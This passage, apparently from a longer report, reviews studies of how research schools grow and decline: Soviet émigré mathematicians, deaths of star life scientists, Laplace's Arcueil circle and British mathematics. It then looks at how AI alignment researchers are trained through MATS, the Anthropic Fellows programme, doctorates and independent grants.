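Soviet mathematicians spent decades largely cut off from the West. The authorities opened their letters and required special permission to publish abroad. In 1936 they accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, of saving his best results for foreign journals, and from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely at home. Schools such as Andrei Kolmogorov's at Moscow State University took mathematics in different directions from the Americans. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations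 for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 established mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians whose topics overlapped with Soviet ones to those whose topics did not. The émigrés were strong competitors, and between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré to the United States published 27 papers, while the average American who had been active before 1990 published 7.

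Borjas and Doran measured overlap in three ways. The easiest to follow is the index of similarity, which compares how an American had divided his or her papers among 63 fields with how Soviet mathematicians as a whole had divided theirs:

similarity = 1 − ½ × (sum over all fields of the difference between the two shares).

Suppose there were only three fields, and Soviet mathematicians wrote 60 per cent of their papers on differential equations, 30 per cent on probability and 10 per cent on statistics. The first measure of similarity is one minus half the sum of the differences in shares. An American with shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent differs by 10, 10 and 0 points, so the similarity is 1 − ½ × 0.20 = 0.9. An American with shares of 0, 20 and 80 per cent differs by 60, 10 and 70 points, so the similarity is 0.3. The second measure is the correlation between the two sets of shares. The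 third gives more weight to the fields in which Soviet mathematicians published the most. All three use only papers from before 1990, when hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to open up.

Borjas and Doran then estimated whether output changed more after 1992 for people with greater overlap:

papers in a year = mathematician effect + year effect + experience + *θ* × overlap (from 1992) + error.

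The mathematician effect removes lasting differences in ability between mathematicians, as the department effect in Waldinger's model did for departments. With the correlation measure, *θ* was about −0.13. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, a mathematician whose topics matched the Soviet ones perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers than one whose topics were unrelated, a gap of about a third of the average output.

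Few Americans came close to a perfect match. Among those who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3 per cent. The losses fell mainly on a minority. The most similar quarter of mathematicians published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, a fifth fewer than expected from their earlier careers. They also wrote about 15 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited tenth.

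Younger mathematicians suffered most. Those in their first ten years of publishing became much more likely to stop publishing if their work overlapped with the Soviet work. A younger mathematician whose university hired an émigré was about 10 percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while older colleagues were unaffected. Those who left typically went to places that produced about 90 per cent fewer papers. Borjas and Doran doubt that universities hired émigrés because younger mathematicians had already failed to get permanent posts, since the émigrés were usually much more senior.

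Doctoral students are the most relevant group for research schools. Only about 3 per cent had an émigré adviser. These students later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, although stronger students may have sought out the émigrés. Students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics published less after 1992, and by Borjas and Doran's rough calculation this loss outweighed the gain to the émigrés' students.

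### Whether American mathematics grew

Borjas and Doran also compared the total number of papers with the number they predicted from the Americans' earlier careers. Between 1992 and 1999, the established Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than predicted, and the émigrés added about 370. The total was therefore slightly lower than predicted, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

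The long-run result is less clear. Up to 2008, the two groups together published about 284 more papers a year than predicted. This estimate is so uncertain that the émigrés may have added nothing to the total or may have added all of the roughly 430 papers they wrote each year. Borjas and Doran are right that there is no sign of a large increase, but their long-run figures are consistent with a moderate one.

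Borjas and Doran's total also leaves out Americans who first published after 1989, because they predicted output from people's earlier careers. If a new generation had taken up Soviet topics in large numbers, the total would have missed most of their output. In chemistry, nearly all the growth came from people who began after the émigrés arrived. Established researchers gained nothing in either study, so the two results disagree less than they seem to.

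### What Americans gained from Soviet ideas

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, looked for benefits from the Soviet collapse, which they treated as a sudden release of knowledge. They studied papers by non-Soviet mathematicians and compared the 20 years before 1990 with the 20 years after. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the fields where Soviet work was strongest, and from 1.26 to 1.55 where it was weakest. Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong fields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more narrowly. Agrawal and colleagues think there was so much new material that mathematicians had to divide it between them.

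Competition for jobs could also have pushed people to collaborate, so the researchers checked journals in Japan, where hardly any Soviet mathematicians moved, and found the same pattern. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect outside the United States.

These results show that Western mathematicians used Soviet ideas, but larger teams are not evidence of more or better mathematics. Borjas and Doran gave every author full credit for a joint paper, so larger teams should have raised each person's paper count, which makes the Americans' losses more striking.

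Ina Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014) cites estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers came to the United States in the 1990s. Her *Immigration and Ideas* (2015) follows the ideas of individual scientists by comparing their Soviet-era papers with similar papers. After a scientist moved, Americans cited his or her old papers more often. The increase was greatest for influential papers and for those that Americans could already obtain. Access to a paper had evidently not been enough to spread its ideas, as in Collins's study of the TEA laser, although an author's arrival may simply have reminded people that the paper existed.

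Borjas and Doran acknowledge that Americans learned from the arrivals. They repeat the story of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on it. But they argue that competition outweighed such gains for most people. Americans whose interests overlapped with the émigrés' avoided the losses if they wrote papers with one of them, producing as many highly cited papers as before but no more. These coauthors may have been more able to begin with, since the émigrés could choose their partners.

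The two economists later studied the mathematicians the émigrés had left behind. In *Which Peers Matter?* they again found strong competition between people working on similar ideas, but also gains when able researchers collaborated directly. Waldinger likewise found that close collaboration was important among German physicists and chemists.

### Why the two inflows had different effects

Competition hurts established researchers most when the number of posts is fixed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty in American mathematics departments that awarded doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the 82 strongest departments it fell. In 1991–92 citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired faculty, while 12 per cent of new American doctorates were unemployed. Harvard's president and Arthur Jaffe, who chaired its mathematics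 department, asked 54 foundations for money to help place Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused.

Journals also have limited space, so a paper by an émigré could take the place of one by an American, while a patent does not use up room that another invention needs. Moser and colleagues point out this difference. Counting papers in established journals would therefore hide some growth in knowledge that counting patents would reveal.

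Borjas and Doran tested their explanation by comparing countries. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians whose interests overlapped with the émigrés' lost more where the émigrés were more numerous and distinguished relative to the local community, and where local mathematicians competed for space in international journals. These two factors accounted for most of the variation. A comparison of only ten countries is suggestive at best, and the relationship was weaker across all 26 countries they examined.

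The evidence that American chemistry had room to grow is less direct, since Moser and colleagues did not count posts. American invention had been relatively weak in the émigrés' fields, and chemists could find work in industry as well as in universities. Jobs in chemistry were also scarce in the 1930s, and many universities did not want Jewish scientists, but the gain in patents was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, long after the Depression had ended. Americans entered the émigré chemists' fields in larger numbers, whereas Borjas and Doran found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received the most émigrés.

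The two inflows also differed in decade, subject and the quality of the arrivals, among other things, so these two cases cannot prove that room to grow caused the different outcomes. Room to grow is still the best-supported explanation, because it also accounts for the heavier losses among younger mathematicians and the differences between countries.

### Senior arrivals in an open field and a crowded one

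Suppose a field has 100 posts and ten senior researchers arrive, each as productive as three junior ones. If the field creates ten posts for them, its output rises by the equivalent of 30 junior researchers. If it creates none, ten junior researchers lose their posts to them and the gain is 20. The field also loses ten people who might have become senior and trained others, a loss that will not appear in its output for years.

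Many people want to enter alignment, and MATS attracts far more applicants than it can take, but positions and experienced supervision are scarce. A senior scientist who moves into alignment with a secure university position, as Paul Hansma moved into microscopy at Santa Barbara, can take on students without taking a position from anyone else. One who fills a vacancy at an alignment organisation may supervise well but will also compete with the newcomers the field is trying to keep. Whether recruiting senior scientists helps therefore depends on what money and positions come with them.

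Alignment researchers publish much of their work online, so journal space constrains them less. Borjas and Doran suggest that new work enters a field only when its leading researchers take the time to read it, which may be a harder limit to remove. Alignment has few such researchers, and a large group of arrivals with unfamiliar methods could overload them even if there were enough jobs.

The benefits may also take a long time to appear. The people who shared patents with the émigré chemists became much more active only after 1940, at least seven years after the first dismissals, and American patenting in the émigrés' fields did not peak until the 1950s. The émigrés had to find jobs first, often in a second or third country, and then train people. Senior scientists who change field without having to flee should be able to train people sooner, but they would still have to learn the new subject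 before teaching it.

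## Why research schools decline

The émigrés' effect on the fields they joined depended on how much room those fields had for newcomers. Economists have also studied the opposite case, the loss of a leading scientist, to find out what a leader contributed and to whom. They use unexpected deaths because these remove one person from a field while its other researchers and laboratories stay in place.

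### Co-authors who lost a leading scientist

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Between 1979 and 2003, 248 of them died at 67 or younger while still doing research. The study excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have foreseen, which left 112.

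These 112 stars had 5,267 co-authors on medical school faculties. The team matched 96 per cent of these co-authors with a co-author of a star who was still alive. Each pair had similar career ages, publication records and histories of working with their own stars. The team measured output by counting papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

After the death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by about 5 per cent excluding papers written with the star. The gap became statistically significant after three or four years and never closed. Earlier drafts of *Superstar Extinction* estimated a fall of 8 to 18 per cent from 137 deaths (2007) and 5 to 10 per cent from 161 deaths (2008). The estimated loss therefore depends somewhat on which deaths are included, but all three versions found one.

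Co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17 per cent of their output, while the others lost about 6 per cent. Those who worked at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, which fits Waldinger's finding that German professors could lose good departmental colleagues without publishing less. Co-authors of the best-funded stars also lost no more than other co-authors. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas. However, the difference between the 17 and 6 per cent losses is only just statistically significant, and they could not rule out that some stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

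The study provides little evidence about students. About 8 per cent of the co-authors had trained under the star, and they lost no more than the other co-authors. But the data include only former trainees who already had faculty posts, so they leave out anyone who lost a supervisor halfway through a doctorate.

### Newcomers after a leader's death

The co-author data could not show what happened to scientists who had never worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied them as well. The title comes from Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The stars were 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness, and the main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

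The team wanted to see how citations and co-authorship changed, so they first had to define each star's field without using either. They took the papers from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, a PubMed algorithm listed the most similar articles, using subject keywords assigned by professional indexers and the words in titles and abstracts. Each list counted as one subfield.

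Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. For one of them, on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm found 72 related articles. These subfields are narrow, and half of all pairs belonging to the same star had no articles in common.

The team matched each deceased star's paper with papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus. The articles most similar to each match formed a control subfield. The sample had 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. The two groups' output had followed similar paths up to the death, although the team had not matched them on output.

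The estimates compare changes in subfields that lost a star with changes in control subfields. NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016) summarised an earlier version of the study, which had a much larger figure for collaborators.

| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | 2016 summary | Published in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −40% | −20.7% |
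| By everyone else | +8% | +8.6% |
| All papers, excluding the star's own | – | +5.2% |

Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so a small rise in everyone else's output could outweigh a large fall in theirs. Of every 100 papers, the collaborators' 11 would fall to about 9 and the other 89 would rise to about 97. The overall increase of 5.2 per cent could still be due to chance. The 8.6 per cent rise among non-collaborators is better supported, since it barely changed between versions and stayed similar under other statistical methods.

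Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few were new to science. The number of papers that later became very highly cited rose most, while the number of little-cited papers fell slightly. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research from outside it and mostly did not cite the star. By one measure, their papers added new ideas without pushing out the old ones.

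The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they wrote fewer papers in other subfields. The deaths therefore changed the direction of research more clearly than its amount. Azoulay and colleagues could not tell how valuable the abandoned work would have been.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of these stars had been in a position to keep newcomers out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Newcomers arrived mainly in subfields where the star had been especially eminent, as measured by papers, citations, grants or share of the subfield's articles. Azoulay and colleagues inferred that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such eminent scientists.

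Publication records do not show why outsiders stayed away. Some may have deferred to the star, while others may have expected the star to solve the best problems first and sensibly worked on something else. The star's presence kept people away in both cases, but only deference would mean that good ideas had gone unheard.

Some subfields stayed largely closed after the star's death. Growth was weaker where the articles covered very similar ground and cited one another, and where the same people often wrote papers together. It was also weaker where the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, written many editorials (a sign that they edited journals) or held a large share of the funding. A leader's colleagues could apparently protect a programme after the leader died. This evidence is only suggestive, since many of the differences are not statistically significant and closed subfields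 may have differed from open ones in other ways.

### Helping members and deterring rivals

A leading scientist can therefore help members of a group while discouraging others from entering the field. The evidence for the help comes from the co-authors and from the doctoral students Waldinger studied, whose careers suffered when they lost good professors. Judging a research school only by its members' careers misses the papers that outsiders decided not to write.

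Stars who deterred newcomers may still have done their fields more good than harm. The subfields that gained most from newcomers were those in which the star had been losing momentum, and the study did not measure what the same person had contributed 20 years earlier. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that a dominant leader might be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods allow researchers to build on each other's work, but they could not test this. Alignment is at that early stage, so the study gives little indication of whether leading alignment researchers should worry about deterring others.

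The results may not apply to every established science either. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields. Where research needs rare equipment, the people who control the equipment may choose the leader's successor.

### The rise and fall of Laplacian physics

A school can also decline while its leader is alive. The historian Robert Fox traced one such case, the physics that Pierre-Simon Laplace directed in Napoleonic Paris. Laplace, famous for explaining the motions of the planets by gravity, hoped to explain physics on Earth in a similar way. He attributed the bending of light, the cohesion of solids and even chemical reactions to forces that act between particles over tiny distances, and he treated heat as a weightless fluid. One of the programme's successes was his proof that the height to which a liquid rises in a narrow tube is almost inversely proportional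 to the tube's width. Much of his theory of this effect survives in modern textbooks.

Laplace had the wealth and influence to attract others to this work. *Pierre Simon Laplace 1749-1827*, in the London Review of Books, describes the Sunday afternoons when he received disciples and visitors at Arcueil, near Paris. The disciples could use the private laboratory of Berthollet, his neighbour there. Hannaway later called this circle a research school. Laplace gave able young graduates problems to work on, and in return often helped them find a post. They included Jean-Baptiste Biot, Siméon-Denis Poisson and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, who later taught Liebig.

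Laplace also influenced the prize competitions of the Institute, which had taken over the role of the French academy of sciences. In 1808 the Institute asked for a mathematical theory of double refraction, the splitting of a light ray by certain crystals. Étienne-Louis Malus, a recent recruit to Arcueil, won with the kind of theory Laplace wanted.

Work on the speed of sound shows how such a circle could mislead itself. Newton's formula gave too low a speed because, as Laplace realised, a sound wave heats the air it compresses. Laplace multiplied Newton's result by the square root of γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. Matching the measured speed required a γ of about 1.43, and in 1816 Laplace calculated 1.5. But he had relied on measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had won another Institute prize with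 experiments done at Arcueil. They had wrongly found that compressed air needs less heat to warm it, so the close agreement was luck. In the 1820s the same error seemed to confirm Laplace's theory of heat.

Regular meetings at Arcueil stopped in 1813, and Laplace's influence on physics weakened soon afterwards. In 1816 Sophie Germain won the Institute's prize for a theory of vibrating surfaces that broke with his approach. Augustin Fresnel won the 1819 prize on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, by treating light as a wave, while Laplace and his followers treated it as a stream of particles. Fresnel's main supporter was François Arago, who had belonged to the Arcueil circle. Biot defended the particle theory, quarrelled with Arago and largely withdrew from scientific life in 1822. Poisson remained loyal, but in 1823 he derived most of Laplace's results on heat in gases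 without using Laplace's account of how the particles behaved.

Laplace did not change his mind, and published his most elaborate theory of heat between 1821 and 1823. Almost nobody responded to it. He had also lost friends over his politics. He had voted to depose Napoleon, who had honoured him, and then supported the restored monarchy so faithfully that liberals despised him. It is difficult to separate the effect of his unpopularity from that of the scientific objections.

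French physics did well as Laplace's school declined. In *The Background to the Discovery of Dulong and Petit's Law* (1968), Fox argued that French science was ripe for decline in 1815 and might have declined if the disciples of Laplace and Berthollet had carried on unchanged. As with the life scientists who died, newcomers with different ideas took up the field's central questions. But these newcomers succeeded while Laplace was alive, and won prizes from the Institute he had dominated. The Institute had even honoured Joseph Fourier's independent theory of heat in 1811, at the height of Laplace's power. The Victorian Web reports Fox's view that Laplacian physics never enjoyed universal success.

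Laplace's research programme outlasted his school. Joseph Boussinesq developed Laplace's molecular physics in the second half of the nineteenth century and made important contributions to the study of elasticity and fluids (Príncipe, 2015, *La physique laplacienne dans la seconde moitié du XIXe siècle*). The school therefore seems to have declined because its members stopped pursuing the programme together, even though it still offered useful problems.

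### A tradition that outlived its problems

British mathematics in the same period shows how a tradition can survive after others have taken up its most productive problems. Newton's followers in Britain kept his version of calculus and his notation. Mathematicians on the Continent developed Gottfried Leibniz's notation into a much more flexible tool and used it to open up new subjects, including Laplace's work on the planets. By 1800 few people in Britain could read that work easily.

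British teachers kept writing textbooks in the old style, and students kept buying them. When William Dealtry's textbook reached a second edition, the young mathematician John Herschel took its success as proof of how far Britain had to go. He thought the book's disconnected applications harmed students. Herschel and two other Cambridge students, Charles Babbage and George Peacock, had founded a society to promote the Continental methods in 1812. They translated a French textbook, and Peacock used the new notation when he became a university examiner in 1817.

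The British mathematicians were a much looser group than Geison's definition requires, and their tradition lasted partly because teaching and examinations did not depend on new discoveries. Servos quotes Merz on a similar case in Germany, where most universities had at least one representative of the "Philosophy of Nature", a speculative approach that those who wanted an exact science had to shake off. In both countries, a tradition kept going because its members held posts and trained students, so its survival was not evidence that its research was still productive.

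### Four causes of decline

Loss of people is the explanation for decline with the strongest quantitative support, because the studies of dismissals and deaths had comparison groups. They show that students and co-authors are worse off when a leader is dismissed or dies, though the wider field may not be. They do not show how often schools decline for this reason, since economists studied deaths and mass dismissals because their causes lay outside the schools.

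The evidence on money comes mostly from individual cases, such as the fullerene group in Los Angeles that broke up when its leader fell into debt. *Below the Surface* (2026) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1978 argument that each fundamental advance requires exponentially more resources, even though there is still plenty to discover. If every advance cost twice as much as the one before, a school that doubled its total spending would gain only about one more advance. A school could therefore slow down on a steady budget without doing anything wrong.

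The way funders distribute money may also contribute to decline. In a satirical story from 1948, the physicist Leo Szilard described having scientists review grant applications as a way to slow science down. This has since become the main way many countries fund research. Szilard's story is not evidence, but the leaders whom Heinze and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that grant agencies preferred predictable results.

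Most figures on the exhaustion of research problems don't concern individual schools. *Below the Surface* cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 per cent a year. The figure compares economic growth with research effort across the whole country, so it cannot show whether a particular group has run out of problems.

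In the 2019 study, the number of papers in a subfield rose, peaked and then fell even where the star lived. This seems to be more direct evidence that schools exhaust their problems, but the pattern may come as much from the study's method. The team built each subfield around papers from a five-year period, and similar articles would naturally cluster around the same years.

Schools may also decline because they close themselves to criticism. This cause is prominent in the case histories but has the weakest quantitative support. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme degenerating when it stopped generating new predictions and theories. Laplace's last theory of heat comes close, because he chose its assumptions about invisible particles to fit known gas laws. Servos warns that such judgments are difficult even in hindsight. They are harder still for people inside a school,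 as the disagreement over sparse autoencoders shows. Google DeepMind's team, however, changed direction without losing its leader.

Some recent work looks for closure in scientists as they age. Haochuan Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that, among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a highly disruptive paper fell sharply with career age. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the works it references. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the result shows only that younger and older researchers cite differently. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the link with age and suggests that the index may mostly capture how far papers generalise existing ideas, rather than whether they lay new foundations.

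*Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with more first-time authors tended to write more disruptive papers. One proposed reason is that experienced scientists find it harder to unlearn their assumptions. But beginners may also join different kinds of projects, so the study doesn't show that adding them makes a team's work more disruptive.

Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices. In their data, most of the growth after a death came in subfields whose star had died relatively young. The effect for older stars was small and uncertain. The leader's old age was therefore probably not what kept outsiders away from these subfields.

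## How alignment researchers are trained now

Alignment groups are too young for anyone to have studied how they decline, but how they take in newcomers is fairly well documented. Several training programmes publish figures on their applicants and alumni, and at least one person has tried to count everyone in the field.

### How many people there are and where they work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people did technical research on AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 did non-technical work, up from 100. The totals are rough because they come from listing the field's organisations and guessing what share of each one's staff worked on safety. One commenter thought they were much too low. A count based on organisations can easily miss people such as doctoral students in ordinary computer science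 departments.

If the growth rate is about right, it explains much of the shortage of experience. Even if nobody had left the field since 2022, half of the technical researchers in 2025 would have had less than three years' experience in it.

Most fields train their researchers in universities, but much of the work in this one goes on elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how companies and non-profits increasingly do the research. Training a leading AI model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford. The average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also pays for much of the field.)

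Alignment researchers are spread across companies, non-profits and universities, and some work for governments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which lists what researchers still did not understand about the inside of neural networks, has contributors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as FAR AI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. In government, the UK's AI Security Institute supplies mentors to training programmes, and by late 2025 Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

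Interpretability makes up a large part of the technical work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on taking networks apart to see how they function. That would be between a sixth and a third of the 600, although the two estimates may not cover the same people.

### Getting into MATS

MATS is the best-documented way into alignment research. According to MATS, its summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, compared with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Admission now takes several months, and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that almost all applicants are rejected.

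| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a mentor's test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Made a mentor's list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A language model did the first screening, and language models also scored the applications that passed it. For experimental work, which attracted three-quarters of the applicants, research skill made up half of the score, technical skill 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research part by 0.85 for people with experience in an adjacent area and by 0.6 for people from a distant one. An applicant from a distant field with full marks on everything would therefore have scored

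0.5 × 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.8,

a fifth less than an equally good applicant who had already worked on the topic. About 60 per cent of the people who passed the first screening went out at this point, so a fifth could easily decide the matter. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, MATS looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". Simon Flexner found such people for the Rockefeller Institute by hiring outsiders, and this formula works against them, although it may well pick those who will be useful soonest.

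The optional test of research taste asked applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. Mentors listed 26 of the 55 applicants with the top score and 6 of the 50 with the lowest. But in random pairs of one listed and one unlisted applicant, the listed applicant had the higher score only 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

Even these results may overstate the test's value. Mentors had apparently seen the grades, so the grades may have predicted their choices partly because mentors relied on them. MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test. They averaged 64.2 points, close to the 64.4 average of applicants in the top grade, but mentors listed only three of them. An AI model could evidently write answers that the graders thought excellent, so a high score on an unsupervised test is weak evidence of taste. MATS has nevertheless given such tests a larger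 role, and applicants for experimental work in the winter 2027 cohort took them before any mentor saw their applications.

Applications are a poor guide to how mentors will later rate fellows. In three cohorts, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. With several predictors and only about 60 people in each cohort, some of that is probably due to chance. MATS concluded that ranking the best applicants against each other is "largely guesswork". The applications may predict poorly partly because everyone admitted had already scored well, which leaves few differences to work with. The ratings may also be unreliable, since Baig and colleagues found that experts judging the same proposals agreed little more often than chance.

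### Ten to twelve weeks with a mentor

Each MATS stream is a small group led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Fellows work on it full-time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. They write a research plan halfway through and present their results to the other fellows at the end. Mentors must give each fellow at least an hour a week, and many also answer messages between meetings. Fellows also talk weekly to a research manager, a MATS staff member who keeps the project moving. Liebig's paid assistant at Giessen probably did similar work.

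Most fellows do not have to find their own problem. In the largest group of streams, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out and state their preferences. The person who pitched a project then becomes its main mentor and decides its key milestones. Like Liebig's programme, this suits people who can do careful work but have little research taste yet. It also gives them a week's practice in choosing problems.

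Some mentors say openly what they can and can't teach in the time available. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, tells applicants on the MATS website that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast. He therefore looks for people who are already quick and supplies much of the direction himself. Zuckerman's laureates remembered learning mostly how to choose problems, but they had years with their teachers.

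Neel Nanda, also at Google DeepMind, selects his fellows through a trial. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would spend five weeks in an online programme, and only some would continue into the summer. He should learn more from watching candidates do research for five weeks than from an application. But because the fellows he keeps have already done well under him, their later success is particularly hard to credit to his teaching.

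Fellows may then apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants got one. The main programme guarantees an hour a week with a mentor, or about 12 hours in total, and a year's extension adds about 50. Fellows spend much more time in an office with other fellows, and alumni have told MATS that these contacts mattered most to them years later.

### What alumni do afterwards

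According to MATS's latest figures, 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency or security. An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, put the share at about 80 per cent of 446 fellows, or roughly 360 people. The field count for 2025 was 1,100. The 360 and 1,100 figures do not cover quite the same work, but if they are roughly comparable, about a third of the field has been through MATS. About a tenth of alumni have helped to found a company or organisation.

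How many fellows publish depends heavily on whether they stay for the extension. The table is based on MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which counts each person under the last phase they attended.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% of 26 | 76% of 25 |
| 6 | 62% of 42 | 94% of 33 |
| 7 | 70% of 27 | 80% of 46 |
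| 8 | 48% of 21 | 63% of 75 |

In every cohort, the fellows who stayed were more likely to publish. They had more time and supervision, but they had also shown enough promise to win the extension, and the table does not show how much each of these mattered. The lower figures for cohort 8 mean little, because its fellows had about a year less to publish than those in cohort 6.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that in two cohorts the best single predictor of publishing afterwards was a score for the applicant's earlier publications. This would be expected if the programme selects people who were already likely to publish, though the programme could also have an effect.

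*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed one group for about five months after a MATS extension. By December 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were taking doctorates, 6 per cent had joined a technical safety organisation and 17 per cent had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but the retrospective reports no clear case of anyone who did. The percentages fit a group of about 18 people, so one more hire would have changed them noticeably.

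None of this evidence compares alumni with similar people who did not attend. MATS warns that respondents to its 2025 survey of 123 alumni were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their views of how much the programme helped them are subjective. Mentors' ratings have averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, but the mentors were rating their own fellows. MATS has the names of the 63 applicants for summer 2026 whom mentors listed and who were put on the waiting list. The obvious comparison would be between their careers and those of the 126 applicants who got offers.

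### A company, a doctorate or a grant

Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. As in the large MATS streams, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. In early 2026, Anthropic's stipend was $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. MATS paid its autumn fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals.

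Fellows aim to produce a public result, and Anthropic reports that more than 65 per cent of them have published work from their fellowship, such as TASTE. An earlier advertisement, for the May and July 2026 cohorts, put the figure at over 80 per cent. The figure may have fallen because the newest fellows have not finished, or because the programme became less selective as it grew. By September 2026 the programme had also widened to include tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

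More than 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work on safety full-time at Anthropic. This differs greatly from the 2024 MATS group, but the fellowship is partly a four-month job interview. A company can also teach trainees which questions to avoid. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that people chose projects partly based on whether the company's reviewers would let them publish the results.

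A doctorate takes longer, usually about five years, and gives a student far more time with a supervisor. Supervisors are easier to find than they used to be. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had thought alignment "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a very hot topic. But Krueger thinks many students believe they need access to a company's models to do relevant work, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

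Independent researchers live on grants and publish on forums such as LessWrong. This is the easiest way to start, because nobody has to admit them, but it may be the hardest way to learn much, because no mentor is obliged to read their work. Personal connections therefore matter a good deal. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he would need to vet a stranger from the internet but not someone he already knew. Jewish academics who escaped Germany relied on former colleagues in much the same way.

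Training outside universities can leave researchers unaware of earlier work. Some researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that interpretability trainees rediscover existing methods. Doctoral students make this mistake too, but they usually have an adviser who has read the older papers.

### What limits the programmes

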